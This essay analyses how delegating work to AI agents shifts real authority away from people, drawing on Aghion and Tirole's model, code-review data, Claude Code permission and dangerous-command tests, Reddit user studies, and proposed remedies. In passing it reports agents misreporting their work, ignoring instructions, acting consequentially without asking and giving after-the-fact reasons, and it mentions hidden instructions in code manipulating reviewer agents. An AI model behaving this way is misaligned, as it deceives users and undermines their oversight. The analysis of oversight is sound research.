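None of the people in the last column gave the instruction. In the fourth column, the social worker and the mother had nothing to compare their results with, but Sage's staff and Fox could have seen the choices just by looking. So a choice can go unreviewed even when someone can easily see it and has the right to change it.

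### The right to decide and control over what happens

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how this transfer of authority happens between people. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but control little of what it does because the board knows more than they do.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several options that look alike at first. Let *E* be the probability that the superior finds out what each option would bring, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. There are three possible outcomes:

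- With probability *E*, the superior knows. She picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the subordinate knows. He proposes his favourite and she accepts it.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither knows, and they do nothing.

The subordinate's real authority is therefore (1 − *E*)*e*. The superior could still refuse his proposal, but she would then have to choose without knowing the options' payoffs, and at least one option is bad enough that accepting is the better choice. Control can therefore pass to the subordinate even if nobody is lazy or dishonest.

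Her loss from this depends on the congruence parameter, *α*, which lies between 0 and 1. If her favourite option is worth *B* to her, the subordinate's is worth *αB* to her on average. In the simplest version of the model, *α* is the probability that they prefer the same option. Her expected benefit is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the value of the time she spends finding out.

The formula also shows when checking is worth that time. She gets *B* if she finds out and *eαB* on average if she does not, so finding out is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to her. With *α* at 0.9, that is 0.55*B* if the subordinate is informed half the time, but only 0.19*B* if he is informed nine times out of ten. A more capable subordinate therefore gives her less reason to check. His real authority grows both because he is informed more often (*e* rises) and because she finds out less often (*E* falls).

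*α* requires only that the option an AI system tends to pick sometimes differs from the one the person would have picked, not that the system wants anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI in this way, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the tradeoffs can gain real authority even if managers still give final approval.

Part of Aghion and Tirole's theory does not apply to AI systems. They argue that a subordinate works harder if he expects his superior to leave him alone, so a firm does best when its managers have slightly too much to supervise. An AI system doesn't need that encouragement, so a person who loses control over its choices gets no extra effort in return.

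### The same review time for ten times the output

The following figures are invented. A manager at a housing association is responsible for its replies to tenants who ask for repairs, a rent reduction or a move. She has ten hours a week to check replies, and checking one against the tenant's file takes 15 minutes, so she can check 40. Her staff write 50 replies a week until the association gets an AI agent that writes 500, including replies to many tenants who used to hear nothing.

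| | Staff write the replies | The agent writes the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies per week | 50 | 500 |
| Replies the manager checks | 40 | 40 |
| *E* | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| *e* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Real authority of the writer, (1 − *E*)*e* | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Replies the writer decides | 9 | 414 |
| Of those, replies she would have decided differently (*α* = 0.9) | about 1 | about 41 |

The agent is as well informed as the staff were and agrees with the manager as often as they did. She still checks 40 replies a week and corrects some of them. But the writer's share of the decisions has risen from 18% to 83% without anyone at the association deciding that it should.

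The true share may be higher, because the model assumes that a subordinate who knows nothing proposes nothing, whereas the agents in the tests of incomplete instructions rarely stopped to ask. If the agent replies whether or not it understands the tenant's situation, the share rises to 92%, which is every reply the manager does not check.

She could bring *E* back up by hiring more people to check, though how many checkers such work needs is generally an open question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

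### Code review under a target to double output

Software companies keep records that come close to this example. Developers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

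In the tenth month, the company's active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

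Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of the scale. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without commenting. So reviewers were doing at least as much as before, but a much larger share of pull requests had no human review.

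This fits the theory, but not perfectly. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line. Part of the shift was deliberate, because late in the period the company began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The thinner review was also not specific to AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others.

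The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures are even less likely to detect value judgments. If an agent adds a field for a child's date of birth to an order form, the form still works, so nobody has a technical reason to undo the change.

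One company with unlimited budgets for AI tools can't represent the industry, but the pressure seems common. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 developers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. This figure reflects the developers' impressions rather than a count of pull requests.

### How often people overrule a coding agent

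Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. They add that the count needs correcting for subordinates who don't propose what they know a superior will refuse.

Until recently, Claude Code normally asked the user's permission before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected only 3% of these requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work.

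Most commands are harmless, so even a user who read each one carefully would approve nearly all of them. In the terms of the theory, a low rejection rate alone can't show whether *E* is low or *α* is high. Anthropic also ran an experiment to separate the two, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and swapped one permission request per session for a clearly dangerous command that no informed user would have wanted. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Most testers therefore had the power to refuse but had stopped reading the requests, or at least stopped understanding them.

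The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to argue for its own product, "auto mode", in which a classifier rather than the user checks commands. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which is a good reason to prefer it for that purpose. But it checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an agent chooses between two payment companies, the choice is none of these at the time, so auto mode can make the work safer and still leave value-laden choices to the agent.

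The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people use their authority when they are asked to decide at a level they care about. Some of those rejections probably corrected plain mistakes, so the 39% figure does not measure disagreement about values.

### Early choices that bind later ones

Choices also accumulate within a project. Coding agents mostly copied the nearest existing code, and agents with opposing political beliefs drifted further apart with each round of analysis. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by the end of the period, so an agent that copies recent code there is increasingly copying earlier agents.

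Aghion and Tirole's idea of contingent delegation explains why such choices are hard to take back. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior can stop him afterwards only by spending time or money. She overrules him only if she would gain more than she spends. Suppose an agent picks a payment company that costs the baker £500 more over the coming years than one she would have preferred. In the first week, switching takes an hour, and she would do it. After a year of orders, switching costs £2,000, so she sensibly keeps the company. Over that year she has lost real authority over the choice, although she still has the right to change it.

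These pounds are invented, and there seem to be no studies of how quickly the cost of reversal grows in delegated projects.

### Losing the habit of deciding

Over months, people may also stop wanting to decide. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for certain commands, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users did this more often, but did not intervene much more often.

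Much of this transfer may reflect earned trust. Someone who has watched an agent do what she wanted a hundred times has good evidence that *α* is high, so it is reasonable for her to check less. But her evidence mostly concerns whether the code ran. If the agent made a choice she didn't know existed, that choice is missing from her record of its successes and failures. People can also trust too little. *The social consequences of AI delegation* cites decades of research on automation in which some people relied too much on machines and others rejected them after seeing an error.

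It is harder to establish whether people lose the ability to decide. In a white paper summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage argues that each act of delegation determines which kinds of judgment a person practises and which she lets go. He imagines a finance chief who faces 17 open decisions at midnight and tells an agent to "clear the queue". The agent serves her wish to go home at the expense of her inclination to question the assumptions behind those decisions. The argument is plausible but has no data behind it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* finds almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation affects people's ability to think decisions through for themselves.

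The largest relevant study covers conversations, not delegated tasks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "situational disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads the user to a distorted picture of reality, to value judgments that are not authentically her own, or to actions that go against her values. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with substantially higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives rates of one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Anthropic, which took part in the study, stresses that the influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

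At those rates, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 in which a user's beliefs were at serious risk and 1,700 in which a user's actions were. However, the study measured potential for harm, which the researchers inferred from conversations, and they could not observe what users did afterward.

The rates also provide little evidence about silent choices. A chatbot that talks a woman into doubting her partner has distorted her judgment. The personnel manager who received the £15 figure still had her own values, but she never got to apply them to the agent's choice about dropouts. Such a choice can bypass a person's judgment without distorting it, so a search for distorted beliefs would not detect it. Low rates of distorted beliefs are therefore compatible with high rates of unreviewed choices at work.

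### One default in many places

When many people use one system, its defaults also repeat across their work. All 12 search models preferred Walmart, and three different models edited students' essays in much the same direction. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that readers rated stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but those stories were also more alike. *The social consequences of AI delegation* cites several studies in which AI raised the quality or novelty of each person's work while making different people's work more similar.

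Similarity can matter in decisions even if it may not matter much in stories. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed that when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture, society can end up worse off, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods each used before.

Suppose three employers screen job applications independently, and each wrongly rejects 20% of suitable candidates. The chance that all three reject the same suitable candidate is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they then adopt a shared model that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable candidates and gives all three employers the same decision on each person, each employer wrongly rejects half as many suitable candidates as before, but the share rejected by all three rises from 0.8% to 10%.

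In practice, models' outputs vary with instructions, provider and personalisation, and people follow them to varying degrees. *The social consequences of AI delegation* therefore treats uniform decisions as a risk to measure rather than a certainty. Nobody appears to have measured it across many organisations that delegate the same kind of work.

Individual users also have little reason to look for a shared default. Aghion and Tirole show that when several owners split the returns of a project, each tends to check less, because she does all the work of her own checking and gets only part of the benefit. A thousand schools that use the same model are in a similar position. If the model tends to write only to "primary contacts", one head teacher would have to spend a day finding that out, and the other 999 schools would get most of the benefit.

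### From many choices to a loss of influence

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues take this reasoning much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could lose control over its future through a long series of steps that each look sensible, without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people control them explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, competition pushes companies and states to use it, and they then depend less on what people want. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in the others. For example, a company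 that no longer needs many workers can still lobby for laws, while its former workers have less money and bargaining power to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become irreversible and end in catastrophe.

This is a theoretical argument about whole societies, and a misdirected school letter is weak evidence for it. Two of its authors, Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations, so the two works are not independent. Delegated work provides an example of one step in the argument, in which control moves because the system is convenient to use and nobody raises the question of control. It does not show that the later steps follow. The housing association can still dismiss its agent, and its tenants can still complain and vote.

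A more modest test of whether unreviewed choices amount to a transfer of authority is whether the results would change if the person wanted something different. If the housing manager became more generous about rent reductions and told nobody, the 40 replies she checks would change and the other 460 would not. This is true even if the agent agrees with her today, though that agreement makes her loss of authority harmless for now and hard to notice. A single unreviewed letter would hardly count as a transfer, but a whole class of decisions that no longer responds to what she wants does.

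### Staff have always had discretion

The most natural objection is that managers have never decided everything themselves. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a classic study of public services, describes how teachers, police officers and welfare workers use their own judgment in nearly every case. They have too little time for all their clients, so they develop routines, ration their attention and sometimes favour the clients most likely to succeed. Supervisors can't watch every encounter, and no rulebook could cover them all. Lipsky concluded that what these workers do adds up to the public policy people experience, even when it differs from the written law.

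This is right about the past, and it corrects a careless version of the claim about AI. If an agent now chooses which parents get a letter, as the school secretary probably used to, the head teacher has lost little, and the authority has moved from the secretary to a system whose defaults another company shaped. A study limited to what managers control would miss this.

But Lipsky's work offers little reassurance, because he thought that discretion at this scale was political power and that the public often had trouble holding it to account. Some checks did exist. A tenant whom one housing officer didn't help could try another, who might see the case differently. An officer could also notice that a tenant was frightened, or refuse an instruction she thought was wrong. If a single model writes every reply, a tenant who asks again may get an answer based on the same default.

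The objection is strongest when an agent makes only a few decisions and replaces one person who had the same discretion. It also holds where people have made such decisions badly. An overworked officer may treat tenants less fairly than a model would, and nobody can know without comparing the two.

### The right to overrule remains

The baker can change her site, and the housing manager can open any of the 500 replies. On this view, someone who chooses not to intervene is still in charge, just as an editor is still in charge of a page she lets through.

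Aghion and Tirole would agree in some cases. They distinguish a superior who approves because she doesn't know enough to object from one who knows enough and disagrees slightly, but lets the matter go because it isn't important enough. The second superior has given up nothing against her will. The same is true of a developer who has looked at an agent's naming conventions and decided to tolerate them.

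The right to overrule is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what there is to overrule, or who finds out after the choice has become harder to reverse. It is also of little use under time pressure. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less when a decision is more urgent. If she already expects the subordinate's proposal to suit her, she may not investigate at all. A right can also lapse in practice while it still formally exists. In the humanities case, the judge found that the official who held formal authority over the grants had merely allowed others to use his name.

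Still, people who keep formal authority can reverse a transfer, unlike in the world that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The software company could restore human review next month if it accepted slower work. The housing manager could check a random sample of replies and change the agent's instructions.

### A better-informed agent may be worth the loss

Economists and decision theorists would question the assumption that losing real authority is bad. People hand decisions to doctors and financial advisers whose interests differ from theirs, and they are usually right to. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it is rational to delegate decisions to an AI. The answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

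One of their examples shows how much accuracy can be worth. A person has two options, each of which wins 1 in a different one of two possible states of the world and loses 1 in the other. She thinks both states are equally likely, so either option is worth 0 to her. The agent isn't certain of the state either, but it always favors the correct one, with 80% or 90% confidence. It therefore always picks the winning option, so handing over the choice is worth 1. A small difference between her values and the agent's would not cancel that advantage.

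The housing manager's figures give the same result. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a reply is worth *B* to her if she would have made the same decision, and nothing otherwise. Leaving aside the value of her time, her staff's 50 replies a week were worth about 48*B*, while the agent's 500 are worth about 413*B*. She is far better off even though she has lost most of her real authority.

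The average value of a reply, however, has fallen from 0.96*B* to 0.83*B*. A manager cares about the total, but each tenant gets one reply. Tenants who used to hear nothing have gained, while those the staff already served now run a higher risk of a decision the manager would not have made. In both theories, success means getting what the person who delegates wants, so the tenants' interests count only if she cares about them.

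Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a person would be willing to delegate every decision to an agent only if, once she learned its beliefs and values, she would agree with its preference between any two acts. That is close to perfect alignment. For a limited class of decisions, she can tolerate a good deal of disagreement.

An instruction rarely involves only one class of decision. The baker's cake site sounds like a limited task, but it includes both card security, where she may have excellent grounds to trust the agent, and how long to keep birthdays, where she may have none. She can't weigh the agent's values against its accuracy for a decision she doesn't know she has delegated.

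A capable agent also meets problems that the person would never have faced, as Herrmann and colleagues point out. Sage's staff would not have spent Christmas deciding which of 157 people to thank. The question arose because the agents could send so many emails. Even a person who fully trusted an agent's choices might not want it to get into such situations.

So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a person should keep control of everything. It supports leaving an agent the technical choices, and the value-laden ones that the person has considered and is content to delegate. But it is consistent with real authority having moved. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that the agent pursues consistent aims, and they acknowledge that AI systems often do not.

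### More options than before

*The social consequences of AI delegation* warns about uniform decisions but also allows that AI may have the opposite effect. It can give people access to expertise they could not afford and show them alternatives they would not have thought of. Someone who can't pay a lawyer may learn from a chatbot that she can appeal against an eviction. This gives her more real authority over her life, even if the chatbot's account of the law is slightly slanted.

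Similarly, a personnel manager could now afford an overview of alternative analyses that she could never have commissioned from human statisticians. A baker who could never have paid for a website can now make some choices about one.

Whether an AI system widens or narrows a person's choices depends largely on what they ask for. A tenant who asks how to answer her landlord may get three approaches and pick one. If she asks for a letter, she gets one letter, even though the same model could have produced the others. The objection that AI widens people's choices is therefore weaker for finished work than for advice, and people are shifting toward asking for finished work as agents take on longer tasks.

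## Ways to bring the choices before a person

An agent could return some choices to the person it works for by asking her first, reporting to her afterwards or showing her the alternatives. She, the agent's developer or a legislature could also set rules that settle some choices in advance. People who use agents already improvise versions of these remedies, and many have written about how well they work.

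### What users report

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between January and April 2026. They screened these for first-person accounts and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, label each one with the value at stake, the part of the agent involved and whether the agent met or failed the value. They analysed 73,093 posts and sorted 21 values into six groups.

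| Group | What users cared about | Posts in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | Pursuing their own goals while the agent works | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing and approving what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | Money and resources | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether the agent keeps working | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What the agent may access | 44.4% |
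| Equitable access | Who can use the agent at all | 42.8% |

Users were happier with what the agent delivered than with the work of supervising it. The value in question was met in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did a task, and in 29.4% of posts about the effort of watching and checking it.

Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people tend to lump together. A gate is a limit that the user sets once, before the agent starts. A record lets her check the work afterwards, and a request interrupts her while the agent is working. In the posts they read, gates and records were little burden to users. Requests annoyed users when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked where nobody could answer. One user ran the agent on a machine without a screen, so the approval windows never appeared. The distinction rests on a close reading of about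 40 posts, so it is a plausible pattern more than a measured one.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or running language models, for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. The largest groups were wasted time and money or stopping too early (29.0%), ignoring instructions or agreed plans (26.8%), inaccurate accounts of the work (17.3%), and misjudging the limits of the agent's authority (15.7%). There were 276 complaints that an agent had taken a consequential step without asking, compared with 81 about needless questions.

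How often people post about a failure is a poor guide to how often it happens. Mittal and colleagues found no correlation between the two when they surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read descriptions of five kinds of failure. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure. Respondents also expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice.

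A larger limitation of both studies is that people can only write about choices they have discovered. One OpenClaw user learned from his bill that the agent had been running an expensive model 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled. Other silent choices don't show up on a bill. The baker, for example, had no expectation about how long her site would keep old orders, so keeping them for ever can't depart from what she expected.

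### Asking before acting

A simple rule can tell an agent when to ask. Let *p* be the probability that the person would choose differently from the agent, *L* the loss if the agent goes ahead with an option she would have rejected, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. The agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the school's agent plans to write only to primary contacts. It estimates a 30% chance that the head teacher would want to include the other parents. If she would, leaving them out will mean an hour of phone calls and apologies for her, while answering a question takes her two minutes. The expected loss from not asking is 0.3 × 60, or 18 minutes, so the agent should ask. She is just as likely to disagree with its choice of sign-off, but the wrong one would cause her no loss, so *L* is zero and the agent should pick one without asking.

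This calculation counts only the head teacher's time. A parent who hears about the change too late also loses something, and someone has to decide how much that should count. The rule also can't help with a choice that the agent doesn't notice. If the agent assumes "primary contact" means "parent", it has no *p* to estimate.

A question is also less useful if the person answers without reading it. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, and only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. If the head teacher paid attention 13.6% of the time, the question would save her an average of 0.136 × 18, or about 2.4 minutes, barely more than the time it takes up. At 5%, it would save 0.9 minutes, and the agent should not ask. She would probably read a question about separated parents more carefully than a technical command, but the agent still shouldn't ask about the sign-off "just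 in case", because each needless question makes her less likely to read the useful ones.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when models ask before acting, using 156 short invented scenarios. In each, the model read an instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file. It could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students also answered for comparison.

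All ten models asked less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, where the model could always ask a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but it ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40% to 6.7%. The cause is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgments in several ways. For example, the model had to come up with its own action. But a developer who only asks a model what it would do could easily overestimate how often it will consult anyone.

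The benchmark also included pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. Models became 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when the user had not requested the action. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is discouraging for cases like the school letter, where the choice mainly affects people other than the user. However, each feature appeared in only three families of scenarios, and people can see a result without being harmed by it.

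How the agent words the question matters too. When a task ended with a question, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval, "Yes, go ahead with that action." This worked for 117 of the 120 simple requests for permission, but when the model had offered an alternative, the model went ahead with the action only 65% of the time. Most value-laden choices involve alternatives. If an agent asks a head teacher "Primary contacts or both parents?", the answer "yes" doesn't tell it which to choose.

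### Reporting choices afterwards

An agent can report its choices without interrupting anyone. After sending the letter, it could write, "I sent this to primary contacts only. Eleven children have a second parent who did not receive it." The head teacher can't take the letter back, but she can forward it to those parents that afternoon. Reports therefore suit choices that people can still correct. A report would not have helped Rob Pike, because he had already read his email.

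To report a choice, an agent has to recognise that it made one and describe it accurately. In about 10% of the user-reported failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent claimed to have done something it had not. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files when it had left one unchanged. The 10% is a share of complaints, not of all tasks, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work.

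A claim about a file is easy to check, but an agent's explanation of why it chose something is harder to check and probably less reliable. The shopping agents gave reasons that did not match how they had picked. A useful report would therefore concentrate on what the agent did and left out. The head teacher can verify that the new kitchen uses sesame and that the letter does not mention it, but the explanation "I left out the sesame because parents prefer short letters" may have been made up afterwards.

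Mittal and colleagues recommend that the software provide its own evidence, such as screenshots or a short replay, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's account. This would reveal the unchanged file. It would help less with the second parents, because a replay of the agent selecting a list of addresses doesn't show that another list would have been reasonable. A separate program could look for such alternatives, as ForkSCOPE does for data analyses, but that takes more work than saving screenshots.

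Length is another problem, because the baker's site contains hundreds of choices and she would not read a complete list. To shorten the list, the agent would have to judge which choices matter, and that is a value judgment too. But it could sort the list without knowing much about her values, by putting first the choices that affect other people, commit her to spending money or would be hard to reverse. The children's dates of birth and the payment company would then appear near the top, and the colour of a button near the bottom.

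### Showing the alternatives

Sometimes people can't say what they want until they see the alternatives. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows a person the choices behind an answer to an open-ended question. The idea comes from multiverse analysis in statistics, but the choices concern assumptions and values rather than ways to handle data.

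The system arranges the choices as a tree. For the question "Should we fear death?", the user might first choose whether to analyse the concepts involved or to start from the experience of facing death. Her choice leads to further questions and eventually to an answer. She can go back and choose differently, or start from an answer and trace the choices that led to it.

One AI agent writes the tree, and another checks it. The checker tests, for example, whether each option's description matches where the option leads, and whether a reasonable option is missing. A third agent repairs what fails. Ye and colleagues worked with one expert in each of three fields (philosophy, AI alignment and poetry) to adjust the system's criteria for good reasoning. Afterwards, the checks matched the experts' judgments on 91% of new test cases.

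Fifteen students tried it, five in each field. The philosophy students first wrote a short essay with help from ChatGPT, then spent up to 20 minutes with the system and revised the essay. One student reversed their answer, another separated several meanings of the question before answering it, two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one added open questions at the end.

The system's contribution is hard to separate from the effect of the extra time, because no students spent a further 20 minutes with ChatGPT for comparison. Some might have revised their essays anyway. The students' comments are more specific evidence of what the system contributed. One said it had shown how people were "fundamentally interpreting this question differently", which ChatGPT's list of opinions had not made clear. But another found the system overwhelming, and a third worried about losing track of the original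 question.

The options also come from a model. All three agents and the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so if this model tends to overlook an option, the agents could leave it out of the tree and the checker could miss the omission. A user who explores a large tree may feel she has seen everything, so she could be less likely to suspect a gap than if she had read a single answer.

This kind of exploration is far too slow for routine work. The philosophy trees averaged 60 decisions, and the alignment trees averaged 173. If the housing manager spent 20 minutes exploring the alternatives to each of her agent's 500 weekly replies, she would need about 167 hours a week. But she could spend 20 minutes once exploring how the association should answer requests for a rent reduction, and have the agent apply the result to every such request.

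Most tasks don't need a tree. The agent could show the head teacher two openings, one about the saving and one about the vegetables, and she could choose in seconds. A mother buying a lamp might want to see three, each the best by a different standard, such as price, durability or appearance. Three lamps picked by the same standard would give her more options but wouldn't show her the choice between standards.

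### Setting defaults by rule

A person can settle a recurring question once by writing a rule. The housing manager could write, "When a tenant reports damp, offer an inspection before asking for photographs," and stop checking that point in every reply.

Models seem to follow explicit rules well. Pochampally gave three models written policies that determined whether to act or ask, and the models chose correctly in 97.3 to 100% of cases, averaged over those that called for acting and those that called for asking. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues tested also overrode old code almost every time a rule told them to. But the rules in both tests gave a clear answer for every case. A vague rule such as "Treat tenants fairly" would leave the agent nearly as much discretion as no rule.

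Software can enforce some rules without relying on the model to follow them. Ma and colleagues recommend a spending limit that the agent can't exceed, because an alert only tells the user about money the agent has already spent. They also suggest giving a new agent narrow access to files and accounts, which the user can then widen. Such limits would have stopped an agent from emailing strangers, but they can't determine what the agent puts first in a letter it is allowed to write.

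Most people never write rules for their agents, so the developer's rules matter more. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Because such a document applies to every user of a model, it is a sensible place to settle how an agent should generally treat gaps in its instructions. It can't cover details like the sesame or the second parents in advance, and the model still has to interpret the ambiguous principles that Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out.

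A developer's rule also replaces many people's choices with one company's. A published rule is better than an accidental default in one respect, because outsiders can read it and argue with it. But to a user who never reads it, it works like any other default.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Rules written by a company may favour the company. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), proposes that the law should require developers, and the businesses that offer agents to consumers, to act in the user's best interests. Lawyers and doctors have similar duties to their clients and patients. The duty would fall on companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. It would apply only within the task the user delegated, and would start with regulated fields such as health care and finance.

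The proposal has four parts:

- Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They would not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners at the user's expense.
- They would use data from the task only to carry it out, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
- They would get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

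Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it, and because a user may never see the options the agent rejected. If a travel agent books an affiliated hotel, a notice about the affiliation doesn't reveal a cheaper, better-reviewed hotel next door. They also doubt that private lawsuits alone would enforce the duty, because users rarely notice such steering and each one loses little, so they want regulators involved too.

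In August 2026, the United States had no such federal law. Senator Mark Warner had proposed an AI AGENT Act in June, but it was still a discussion draft. It would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid them from letting an agent benefit them in ways that harm the user.

A duty of loyalty deals with choices that serve the agent's maker. It could cover a coding agent that favoured its owner's product, if the preference harmed the user. It helps much less when a default serves nobody, as with the "primary contact" field, or when a model learned to prefer a shop unconnected to its developer.

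A duty of loyalty to the user might even make matters worse for people outside the task. The shoe shop's owner wanted more newsletter subscribers, so an agent loyal to her has a reason to tick the sign-up box in advance. The duty doesn't give customers the protection they need from that agent, but other laws may, such as the European rules that some of those designs violated.

### Using attention where it counts

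All of these remedies depend on someone paying attention. A question, a report and a tree of alternatives are useless if nobody reads them, and rules need an author who has thought about the problem. Supervision disappointed OpenClaw users whatever they valued. In all six groups, posts about the effort it took more often described the value as unmet than met. So adding approval steps may only lead people to approve more often, without paying more attention to the choices.

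If the housing manager checks her 40 replies a week one at a time, she corrects a few and leaves the other 460 unchanged. She would get further by looking for patterns, because she can then write one rule that covers every reply involving the same choice. If the agent makes a choice in 10% of the 500 replies, a random sample of 40 will include it at least once about 99% of the time. A choice made in only 1% of replies will appear in about a third of such samples, so she would miss it in most weeks but probably see it within a couple of months.

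However, she may not notice a choice even when it appears in a reply. She is more likely to spot that the agent always asks tenants for photographs if she reads ten replies about damp together than if she reads each one with its file. The agent could help by grouping similar cases and pointing out what it did the same way in all of them.

An agent can also interrupt people less by grouping its questions. Before it sends the letter, it could ask the head teacher about the second parents and the sesame in one message instead of two, and propose an option for each. But this works only for choices the agent can foresee at the start, and an agent building a website will discover many of its choices along the way.

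These measures reduce how much a person has to read but don't eliminate it. Mittal and colleagues found that experienced users who had been through a failure more often proposed changing their instructions or checking the work themselves, while those who only imagined one more often proposed changing the agent's permissions. One participant routinely read every code change instead of trusting the agent's summary, a careful habit that uses up some of the time delegation was meant to save.

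### Replacing inspection with automated checks

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that other agents should check routine software changes in place of human colleagues. He cites research that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review and mostly catch minor problems. He expects people to approve agent-written code without properly checking it, because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. As agents write faster, more changes wait for review and each one gets less attention.

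His paper offers an argument but no new data, though the falling share of changes reviewed at the software company and the behaviour of Anthropic's testers both support part of it. A check that runs on every change would be better than a sign-off given without real review.

The evidence that agents can replace reviewers is weaker. Much of what Monperrus cites measures whether agents can fix software so that it passes its tests, or write review comments as good as a trained reviewer's. He calls agents' reviews consistent and deterministic, but a language model can give different answers to the same request. He acknowledges that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and suggests using several different models or specialised ones. He also acknowledges that someone could hide instructions in the code to manipulate the reviewer, a problem with no complete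 solution.

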